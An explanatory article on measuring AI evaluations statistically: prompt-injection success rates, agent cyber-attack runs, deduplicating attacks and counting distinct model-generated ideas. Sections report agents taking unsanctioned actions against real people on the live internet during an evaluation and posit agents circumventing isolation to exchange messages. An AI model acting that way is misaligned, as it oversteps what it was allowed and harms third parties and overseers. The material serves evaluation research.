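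Average rates and repeated-attempt rates are easy to confuse. In August 2026, OpenAI added results to its GPT-5.6 card, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on the largest version, Sol, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. This average isn't directly comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5, which is the rate within 15 attempts. On that benchmark, Schneier's figure for Sol is 20.0%.

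Gray Swan's public competition used another measure, the share of all attempts that succeeded. Dziemian (2026), writing for the company, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Someone who breaks a scenario on the fiftieth try adds one success and 49 failures, which lowers the model's success rate if it was above 2%, even though the attacker eventually succeeded.

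## Runs, events and repeated findings in security tests

Red teams can send a chatbot thousands of short prompts. Testing whether an AI agent can break into a computer network takes far more computation per run, so evaluators often have only a few runs. The result also depends on what they count, because one run can contain many steps, several incidents and repeated discoveries of the same weakness.

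The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, AISI estimates. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

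| Measure | April version | Newer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished at least once in ten runs | yes | yes |
| Runs finished | 30% | 60% |
| Exact 95% interval for the success rate | 7–65% | 26–88% |
| At least one of three runs finishes (pass@3) | 71% | 97% |
| All of three runs finish | 0.8% | 17% |

The two versions get the same result on the measure "finished at least once." Their success rates differ by a factor of two, but ten runs are too few to measure them well. If the true success rate were at the lower end of the April interval, three or more completions in ten runs would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

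Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so comparing the counts directly is better. If the two versions were equally good, the nine completions among the twenty runs would split at least this unevenly 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60%. There is other evidence of improvement, however, because the newer version finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

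"Finished at least once" also favors models with more runs. AISI gave Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each with the full budget of 100 million tokens, but some older models had only five. A model that finishes 15% of the time has an 80% chance of at least one completion in ten runs and a 56% chance in five. The shaded bands in AISI's charts also depend on the number of runs. They show the range from the worst run to the best, which tends to widen with more runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

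### Steps within a run

The April version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from those three runs.

An evaluator who treated the steps as separate trials would have 320 trials and a success rate of 69%, with a standard error of only 2.6 percentage points. This is the same mistake as counting unit tests as attempts. Each step in a run depends on the earlier ones, so an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

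The share of steps completed is also a poor guide to how reliable each step is. Suppose an agent has the same chance q of completing every step and stops at its first failure. It completes all 32 steps of the attack with probability q^32. A 30% chance of completing the attack requires a q of 96.3%, and a 60% chance requires 98.4%. In this simple model, reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the chance of completing the attack.

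More runs would make these estimates more precise only for this network. In Milletarì and Kundu's terms, the ten runs are samples of one instance (a specific task) in one scenario (a set of tools and a starting state). Claims about corporate networks in general would require testing more networks. AISI had only two, so it left them out of its estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing. Neither network has active defenders, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

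### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that some agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. The actions were unsuccessful, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes.

The incident affected 8% of runs, but there were 19 actions in total, or about 16 per 100 runs. Someone deciding whether to start another run under the same conditions needs the percentage of runs affected, and someone who has to contact everyone affected needs the action count. Reporting the 19 actions as "16% of runs" would make the share of runs in which anything went wrong look nearly twice as high as it was.

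The number of actions also depends on where one action ends and the next begins. A message and its follow-up could count as one action or two. That choice does not change the number of affected runs, as long as the evaluator agrees that something unsanctioned happened.

If the 19 actions had been spread at random over the 122 runs, they would have affected about 18 runs. They affected only ten, so they were concentrated in certain runs. Part of the reason is that the models behaved differently. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mythos 5 must therefore account for the other nine affected runs. A news site, AlgeriaTech, gives the number of runs for these two models, and if its figures are right the results are:

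| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 16 |

The overall 8% describes none of these groups well. It depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, and a test with more runs of Mythos 5 would probably have produced a higher figure. Mythos 5's 17 actions were also somewhat concentrated in particular runs. If they had been spread at random over its 43 runs, they would have affected about 14.

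The rate also comes from unusual conditions, because AISI had turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. AISI's web page mentions one challenge, but the technical report lists a total of 122 attempts on two challenges. If there were two, the rate may differ between them.

### Agents that exchange messages

The 122 runs may not have been fully independent. Scientific American reports that some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

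The connection between runs is much stronger when agents exchange messages while they work. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator starts 1,200 agents that are supposed to be isolated, but the agents find a way to send each other messages and files. If the evaluator assumes the isolation worked, they will wrongly count the runs as 1,200 independent trials.

Suppose one of 1,200 agents solves the task and posts the solution, and 599 others copy it. The logged success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points under the formula for independent trials. Yet an agent working alone might succeed only once in 1,200 attempts. In that case, the true pass@10 for isolated agents would be 0.8%, but a prediction based on the 50% rate would be 99.9%.

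Shared solutions are a worse problem than the cached copies in the first section, which left the average success rate unbiased. An agent that reads another agent's solution is doing a different task from an agent working alone, so the average no longer estimates how often an isolated agent would succeed. The average can also be too low, because hundreds of agents may follow a plausible mistake in an early message and fail where some of them would have succeeded alone.

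If the goal is to measure how well agents do when they communicate, the average is meaningful but much less precise than it looks. The formula for the effective number of samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), shows how quickly 1,200 agents lose their value as evidence:

| Correlation between agents in a group | Effective number of samples |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

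Measuring the correlation within a group takes several groups, because the evaluator needs to see how much success rates vary from group to group. The whole group is therefore the sensible unit of analysis. To estimate how often 1,200 communicating agents succeed, an evaluator has to restart the entire group several times, with nothing carried over from the last run, and count the groups that succeed.

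### Ninety-eight paths and three services

Researchers sometimes want agents to vary their attacks from run to run, hoping to find more weaknesses. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured both success and variety. Four older models each attacked the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. A run was a full success if the agent got into all three of the server's services.

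| Model | All three services | At least one service | Average services per run | Distinct paths in 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 92% | 2.69 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 69% | 1.93 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 100% | 2.50 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25% | 79% | 1.65 | 69 |

Gemini had the highest rate of full success, but GPT-4o-mini took far more varied paths and was the only model that got into at least one service every time. Which model did best therefore depends on whether a partial break-in counts.

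A path in this study is the sequence of phase labels that a run passes through, such as reconnaissance or an attack on a particular service. Two runs have different paths if even one label differs, so long runs look more varied than short ones. If each step had two equally likely labels, a hundred runs of five steps would contain about 31 distinct paths and a hundred runs of ten steps about 95, even though the choice at each step is the same. GPT-4o-mini's runs averaged 24 steps and Gemini's averaged 16.

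Erdem considers whether the 25-step limit inflated GPT-4o-mini's count. The model's 56 successful runs all took different paths, which he takes as evidence that the variety is genuine. But 49 of those runs reached the limit, so looking only at successes does not remove the effect of length. The test software also tells an agent that seems stuck to move on to the next phase, so the paths partly reflect the software.

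Erdem suggests that GPT-4o-mini's variety makes it better at covering a system's possible weaknesses over repeated runs. His data don't show this for the three services. If an agent gets into service i with probability pᵢ in each run, and the runs are independent, the expected number of different services it reaches in k runs is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k], summed over the services.

This holds even if success on one service makes success on another more likely within a run, because the expected total is the sum of the chances for each service. Success rates on the three services were 92%, 92% and 85% for Gemini, and 69%, 83% and 98% for GPT-4o-mini. The formula gives 2.96 services for Gemini and 2.87 for GPT-4o-mini after two runs, and close to 3 for both after three. More variety between runs raises this total only if it raises the chance of reaching a service that other runs miss.

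Some evidence suggests that the models' approaches differed in a useful way. GPT-4o-mini used one method of moving from one service to another in 49 runs, while Gemini never used it. If that method were the only way into a system, GPT-4o-mini might find it and Gemini might not. Testing this would require a target with many weaknesses, including some that agents rarely find.

### Runs cut short by an outage

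Claude's 61% was affected by overloaded servers at Anthropic. During the experiment, 91 of Claude's 1,135 requests failed. Erdem's software did not retry them, and the failures cut short 39 runs. An earlier draft of the paper mistakenly counted these errors as refusals and reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. After checking the logs, Erdem found no case in which a model still refused after a second request stated that the test was authorized.

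He says that the outage leaves the estimate of Claude's success rate unbiased, but this can't be right if the interrupted runs count as failures. Forty-two runs had at least one failed request, and three of those still succeeded. The other 58 runs had no failed requests, and all 58 were full successes. On uninterrupted runs, Claude therefore did better than Gemini's 85%. The 61% measures how well the model and an overloaded service worked together that night. (Claude also ran at a higher sampling temperature than the others by mistake, so its number of distinct paths is not comparable with theirs.)

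The outage also linked the results of runs close together in time. Claude got into one of the services in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, as the overload worsened. A scanning tool also linked runs by keeping its saved results, so 398 of the 400 runs started with results from earlier ones. Erdem estimates that this saved between 5 and 30 seconds per run without changing the number of steps, so it probably had little effect on the test. Using a fresh copy of the tool for every run would have ruled out any effect.

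### Copies, variants and families of attacks

Erdem's 400 runs produced 877 break-ins, counting each of the three services separately. A security team that received a report of each break-in would have to group reports of the same finding to learn how much there is to fix.

The grouping is harder when the findings are pieces of text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied the online game Tensor Trust. Players write instructions for a language model that guards their account, and use prompt injections to try to break into other players' accounts. The game logged 563,349 attacks between June 2023 and February 2024, including players' tests of their own defenses. Ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, the researchers counted 271,378 distinct texts, which formed 121,226 families of similar texts.

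To compare two texts, the researchers break each into overlapping fragments of five characters. The similarity is the number of fragments the texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If each text has 100 distinct fragments and they share 75, the similarity is 75/125, or 0.6. The researchers take the texts in order of first appearance and put each one in the family whose first member it resembles most, provided the similarity is at least 0.6. Otherwise, they start a new family with it.

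A fixed threshold is much stricter for short texts. A text of 40 characters has 36 fragments, and changing one character in the middle replaces five of them. Two such changes, far enough apart, leave 26 shared fragments out of 46, a similarity of 0.57. A short text with two typing errors would therefore start a new family. In a text of 500 characters, two changes leave a similarity of 0.96.

The threshold also affects conclusions about defense. Many players changed their instructions after a successful attack. Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured how much the success rate of later attacks from the same group fell for those players, over and above any change for other players:

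| What counts as the same attack | Number of different attacks | Extra fall in success after a repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same text, ignoring capitals and spacing | 271,378 | 47.4 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 163,976 | 37.8 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 121,226 | 24.5 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 98,695 | 16.5 points |

A repair looks nearly three times as effective under the narrowest definition as under the broadest. This could be because players mainly blocked the text they had seen and left some room for variants, although each row is also based on a somewhat different set of 126 to 203 break-ins. A defender who tests a repair only against the original text may therefore overestimate how well it works.

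The researchers asked an assistant who did not know the study's purpose to read pairs of texts from the same family. All 130 pairs looked like edited copies, and in 98% of them both texts used the same technique. But all 30 pairs that a threshold of 0.5 joined and 0.6 separated also looked like edited copies. The figure of 121,226 therefore probably overcounts distinct attacks, and overcounts techniques even more, because two players can express the same technique in completely different words.

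Repeated texts also tend to be better attacks, because players copy what works. Players reused a text within a week of receiving it 10.0% of the time if it had succeeded against them and 0.72% if it had simply failed. When attackers used a text they had received before first using it, they succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts they were the first to use. Removing repeats would therefore probably lower the average success rate. Keeping them is right for measuring how many successful attacks a defender faces, but grouping them is better for estimating how many different attacks the defender has to stop.

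### Exact, normalised and structural matching

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 11 public sources into one collection of malicious "skills" and applies three matching rules to it. Skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that users install to give an AI agent new abilities.

| Matching rule | Skills count as the same if | Number left |
| --- | --- | --- |
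| None | – | 8,414 |
| Exact | their contents are identical | 7,562 |
| Normalised | they are identical apart from formatting | 7,539 |
| Structural | an automatic comparison puts them in the same family | 4,588 |

Normalising removed only 23 skills that exact matching had missed. It mattered far more in Tensor Trust, where 36% of the reused attacks differed from the received text in capital letters or spacing. People easily change such details when they retype or edit a short text, but copying a file into a dataset usually preserves them. Normalising would also wrongly merge a working attack with a failed one if they differed only in capital letters or spacing.

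Matching also has to cover all the sources together. Removing repeats within each source separately would leave 7,741 skills, 202 of which repeat material from another source. Matching also turned up 34 skills that some sources labeled malicious and others harmless. Wang and colleagues excluded these from their main benchmark.

They keep each structural family together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so that a detector cannot score well just by recognising a template. They do not delete family members, because two skills built on one template can still do different things. The best detector scored 0.932 out of 1 with a random division and 0.916 with families kept together. When the test skills came from sources absent from training, its score dropped to 0.665, mainly because it flagged 62% of harmless skills. Skills from one source can thus share features that structural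 matching misses, and a benchmark with thousands of families may still represent only a few independent collections.

### Crashes and bugs

Software testers have dealt with repeated findings for much longer. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program and records which ones crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so fuzzers use automatic rules to discard repeats. A common rule treats two crashes as different if their inputs made the program run different parts of its code.

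Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked such rules against the actual bugs in one program by applying the developers' fixes and recording which inputs stopped causing crashes. The fuzzers' rule had counted 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine fixes accounted for all of them. Another common rule, which compares the chain of function calls at the crash, also counted bugs several times and sometimes grouped crashes from different bugs together. The second error is more dangerous because a security team may fix one bug and close the report on both.

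Matching by fix groups findings by their cause, even if their wording or path through the code differs. It works well for ordinary software because a correct fix usually stops every crash from that bug. Prompt injections are harder to sort this way because a defense may only make an attack less likely to work. After Tensor Trust players changed their defenses, the same attack text that had broken in before still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 86%.

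## Four thousand research ideas and how many were different

Software testers can show that two crashes are the same bug if one fix stops both. Research ideas have no such test, so counting how many different ones a model has produced means comparing their texts. The best-known attempt is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long-outdated Anthropic model.

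The ideas covered seven topics, including bias, coding and factuality, and all concerned new ways of prompting language models. For each topic, the model searched for up to 120 papers and ranked them. It then generated 4,000 short "seed ideas" per topic. Each prompt contained six example ideas, ten papers picked at random from the top-ranked ones, and the titles of all the ideas generated so far, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

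To find near-duplicates, Si and colleagues used a small model to turn each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a vector. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by reading pairs of ideas.

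About 200 of the 4,000 ideas generated for each topic, or 5%, were distinct. Across all topics, the project produced 28,000 seed ideas, of which roughly 1,400 were distinct. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the running total levelled off. Since 5% is the average over all batches, the share in the last ones must have been lower, and another 4,000 attempts per topic would probably have added fewer than 200 ideas.

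### Ranking ideas before anyone tries them

Si and colleagues then needed to choose which surviving ideas to send to human reviewers, so they tested AI rankers on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They rewrote the papers as proposals, paired accepted papers with rejected ones, and asked each model which paper in a pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%.

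The ranker used these comparisons in a tournament. Each round paired proposals with similar scores, and the winner of each pair gained a point. After five rounds, the top ten ICLR papers had an average review score of 6.42, compared with 4.69 for the bottom ten. This gap probably overstates the ranker's accuracy, because the researchers tried one to six rounds and chose five for its results. Six rounds gave a gap of 1.30 instead of 1.73. Five rounds also leave many ties. About one paper in 32 wins every match, or 37 of the 1,200, so the choice of ten among them is partly arbitrary.

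The ranker did much worse on the study's own ideas. It sorted ideas from the top and bottom quarters of the human review scores with 53.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The percentages for all five AI evaluators in this test are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that the test used about 60 ideas. If so, the ranker got only two more right than expected from guessing. The human reviewers hardly agreed with one another. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, so even an excellent judge might have scored poorly.

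The paper's first author also picked 49 ideas by hand from the model's output, and 17 of them were among the ranker's 49. Two random selections from about 200 candidates per topic would share only about two ideas. Reviewers gave the ranker's picks an average overall score of 4.83 and the human's picks 5.32. If the 17 shared ideas had the same scores in both sets, the human's other 32 picks averaged 0.75 points higher than the ranker's other 32. Only one person made the human selections, and that person had also helped design the study.

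Reviewers rated the ranker's picks as more novel than the researchers' own ideas, with average scores of 5.62 and 4.86 out of 10. The overall scores were close, at 4.83 and 4.69.

### Scores before and after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether high-scoring ideas led to good research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

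| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas first scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up lower on all four. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on each measure, with a difference of 1.35 points in the overall score. Comparing the drops is fairer than looking at the AI scores alone, because the second panel may have been stricter. The overall score of the human ideas also fell, by 0.63 points.

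It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. If each of the 181 reviews counts as independent evidence, the human ideas score significantly higher on every measure in the table except novelty. But each project received four or five reviews, which are correlated because they judge the same work. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the final differences is significant.

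Scores given before there are results therefore mainly measure how promising a proposal looks. Reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and they overestimated the AI ideas by nearly two points. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the scores before and after the experiments, and the correlation for excitement about the AI ideas was moderately negative. Choosing the most exciting AI proposals from this set would probably not have produced the most exciting papers. A best-of-N system that ranks written ideas has the same problem, even if its judge agrees perfectly with human reviewers.

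### The number of distinct ideas depends on the rule

The figure of 200 distinct ideas also depends on the counting method. For example, there could be four ideas for reducing errors: a model checks its own answer, a second model checks it, two models debate it, and a person judges the debate. If their embeddings lay in one plane at angles of 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, each idea would have a similarity of 0.87 to the next, but the first would have a similarity of 0.5 to the third and 0 to the fourth.

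With a threshold of 0.9, there are four distinct ideas. With a threshold of 0.8, the count depends on the grouping rule. If every idea joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour, all four end up in one cluster, although the first and last have nothing in common. If we compare each idea only with those already kept, we keep two, the first and the third.

Si and colleagues compared each idea with all earlier ones, including those already marked as duplicates. In the order above, their rule keeps only one idea, because the third matches the second. If the third idea had come before the second, the rule would have kept two. It never keeps more ideas than a rule that compares each idea only with kept ones, and it can keep far fewer.

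Comparing with everything also lets accidental matches add up, just as a judge's false positives do over many jailbreak attempts. As an extreme case, suppose that all 4,000 ideas are different but that any two have a 0.5% chance of a similarity above 0.8, independently of other pairs. An idea with i earlier ones then counts as new with probability 0.995^i. The expected number of survivors is

1 + 0.995 + 0.995² + … ≈ 1/0.005 = 200.

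So 4,000 different ideas could produce the reported total, and the share of new ideas would also fall from batch to batch. If each idea were compared only with the kept ideas, about 600 would remain.

The real ideas were certainly not all different, since a model asked 4,000 times about one narrow topic will repeat itself. But reading a small sample of pairs would probably not reveal an error rate of one in 200. The true number of distinct ideas could be well above 200, and people would have to read a sample of the discarded ideas alongside their supposed matches to find out.

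### The chance that the next idea is new

Someone deciding whether to keep sampling doesn't need the total number of possible ideas. The more useful quantity is the chance that the next output will be new, which the Good–Turing estimate gives as

number of clusters seen exactly once / number of outputs.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea largely to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

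It works because any output in the pool could have arrived last, and the last output is new only if no other output belongs to its cluster. The share of outputs that are alone in their clusters therefore estimates how often a last output is new.

The algebra gives the same result. Let p_y be the probability that an output falls in cluster y. After n independent outputs, the next one falls in y, and is the first to do so, with probability p_y(1 − p_y)^n. The expected chance that it is new is the sum over all clusters:

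Σ p_y(1 − p_y)^n.

Among n + 1 outputs, cluster y appears exactly once with probability (n + 1)p_y(1 − p_y)^n. Summing over clusters and dividing by n + 1 gives the same sum as before, Σ_y p_y(1 − p_y)^n, which is the chance that an output is new after n others. *Forking* (2026) points out that the estimate therefore lags by one output. The number of clusters seen exactly once in n outputs, divided by n, equals on average the chance of a new output after n − 1. With a single output, this ratio is always 1.

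Suppose a model writes twenty ideas that form nine clusters, with 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 ideas in them. Five clusters appear once, so the estimated chance that the next idea is new is 5/20, or 25%. With so few outputs, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. The estimate also changes with the similarity rule:

| Change to the pool | Clusters seen once | Estimated chance that the next idea is new |
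| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 25% |
| A looser threshold merges two single ideas into the largest cluster | 3 | 15% |
| A stricter threshold splits the cluster of two | 7 | 35% |
| A cache returns every idea twice, giving forty outputs | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows why the outputs have to be independent. In simulations with independent draws, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely followed the true chance of seeing something new and became more precise with more draws.

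Related methods predict further ahead. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses the numbers of items seen once, twice, three times and so on to predict how many new ones further queries to a language model would find. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has missed. If n₁ fragments have turned up once and n₂ twice, their estimate of the number still unseen is

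n₁(n₁ − 1) / (2(n₂ + 1)).

For the twenty ideas, this gives 5 × 4/(2 × 2) = 5 unseen clusters. This estimate tends to be too low because it is a lower bound on the number of unseen clusters. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their samplers produce fragments in batches, so the draws are not fully independent.

Good–Turing also fits the 4,000 research ideas poorly, because the draws were not independent: each prompt included the titles of the earlier ideas. If the ideas formed at most 200 clusters, no more than 200 could have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next idea is new could not exceed 200/4,000, or 5%. The share of new ideas in the latest batch is better evidence because it doesn't assume that the earlier draws were independent. Neither figure measures the quality of new ideas.

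### Repetition in open-ended answers

Other researchers have measured repetition with different rules. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The main text reports 79% agreement with the human labels, but an appendix reports 71%.

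The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers chose, such as a request for a capital city in Africa, and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty models from 2024 and early 2025 answered each prompt ten times, independently and at a temperature of 1. These are some of the results:

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Utility out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
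| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The utility score combines variety with quality. A reward model scores each answer from 1 to 10, and repeats score zero. Each answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it, because a user may stop reading. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most varied answers of all twenty models, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's, so many of its extra answers must have been poor.

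Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition both within and between models. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar responses to a request typically came from about eight models. In the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

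In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that these similarities need a better baseline. Responses to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of only about 0.11, but they share no subject or format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of response pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Repetition is therefore real, but a similarity of 0.8 often reflects only a shared subject and style. (Jiang and colleagues' paper now calls the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale and not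 a matched baseline.)

The number of clusters also depended heavily on the clustering method. On the 2,150 time metaphors that Jiang and colleagues shared, one method found 42 to 44 clusters, another found five and a third suggested four. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to, and it found a river in 90.2% of responses and weaving in 3.3%. These labels support the claim that one idea dominates, but not that there are two main ones.

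Neither paper has a matched sample of human responses, and people, like the models, may compare time to a river more often than to anything else. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. NoveltyBench has a small human baseline, in which eight of its authors answered the 100 chosen prompts. They gave more varied answers than most of the models, although all eight worked or studied at one university.

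### Prompting for variety and mixing models

Asking for originality can make responses look more varied without adding ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. The strongest rewording, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the embeddings (a measure of how many directions they spread over) from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, calculated from the entropy of the idea labels, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and chance could easily explain that difference. The most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of responses that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the number of ideas is uncertain.

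In NoveltyBench, rewording the request or telling the model to give unique answers helped only a little. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better. Over eight answers, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then roughly matched the variety of the human writers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher on utility. By this measure the extra answers were useful as well as different, although the quality scores came from a reward model. The method has limits over longer runs, since the prompts for the 4,000 research ideas also listed the earlier titles and the model still repeated itself.

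Results for product ideas are more hopeful. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from students and GPT-4 for products that would sell to college students for under $50. AI ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth by customers' stated intention to buy, but they were less varied. Assigning random personas, having the model reason in steps and pooling ideas from several companies' models brought variety close to the human level. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also highlights personas and step-by-step prompting, citing work from 2024.

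Terwiesch and colleagues found that coverage of the range of possible products kept growing from 100 ideas to 1,000, without levelling off. The research ideas did plateau, but over a run of 4,000 and under a different measure, so the two findings are compatible. Purchase intent is also scored before a result exists, so the AI products' advantage might shrink too once someone built and sold them.

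Mixing sources adds variety only if they differ enough from one another. Suppose two outputs from model A express different ideas 80% of the time, two from model B do so 20% of the time, and one from each does so 90% of the time. In a pool drawn equally from both, a quarter of pairs come from A alone, a quarter from B alone and half from both. The chance that two outputs differ is therefore

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

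This is better than the two models' average of 0.50 but worse than using A alone. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) proves that mixing sufficiently different models gives more diversity than their average, and notes that the mixture may not be more diverse than the most diverse model alone. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that when one model reasons in several languages, its combined outputs are more varied than with English alone and often at least as varied as with the best single language. These scores measure only variety.

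The best model for variety may also change with the question. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that no model consistently gave the best set of answers when both variety and quality counted. The paper's router, a program trained to pick one model for each question, outperformed the strongest overall baselines on NoveltyBench's 1,000 real-user prompts. A developer who wants useful variety may therefore do better choosing a model for each question than pooling answers from every model.
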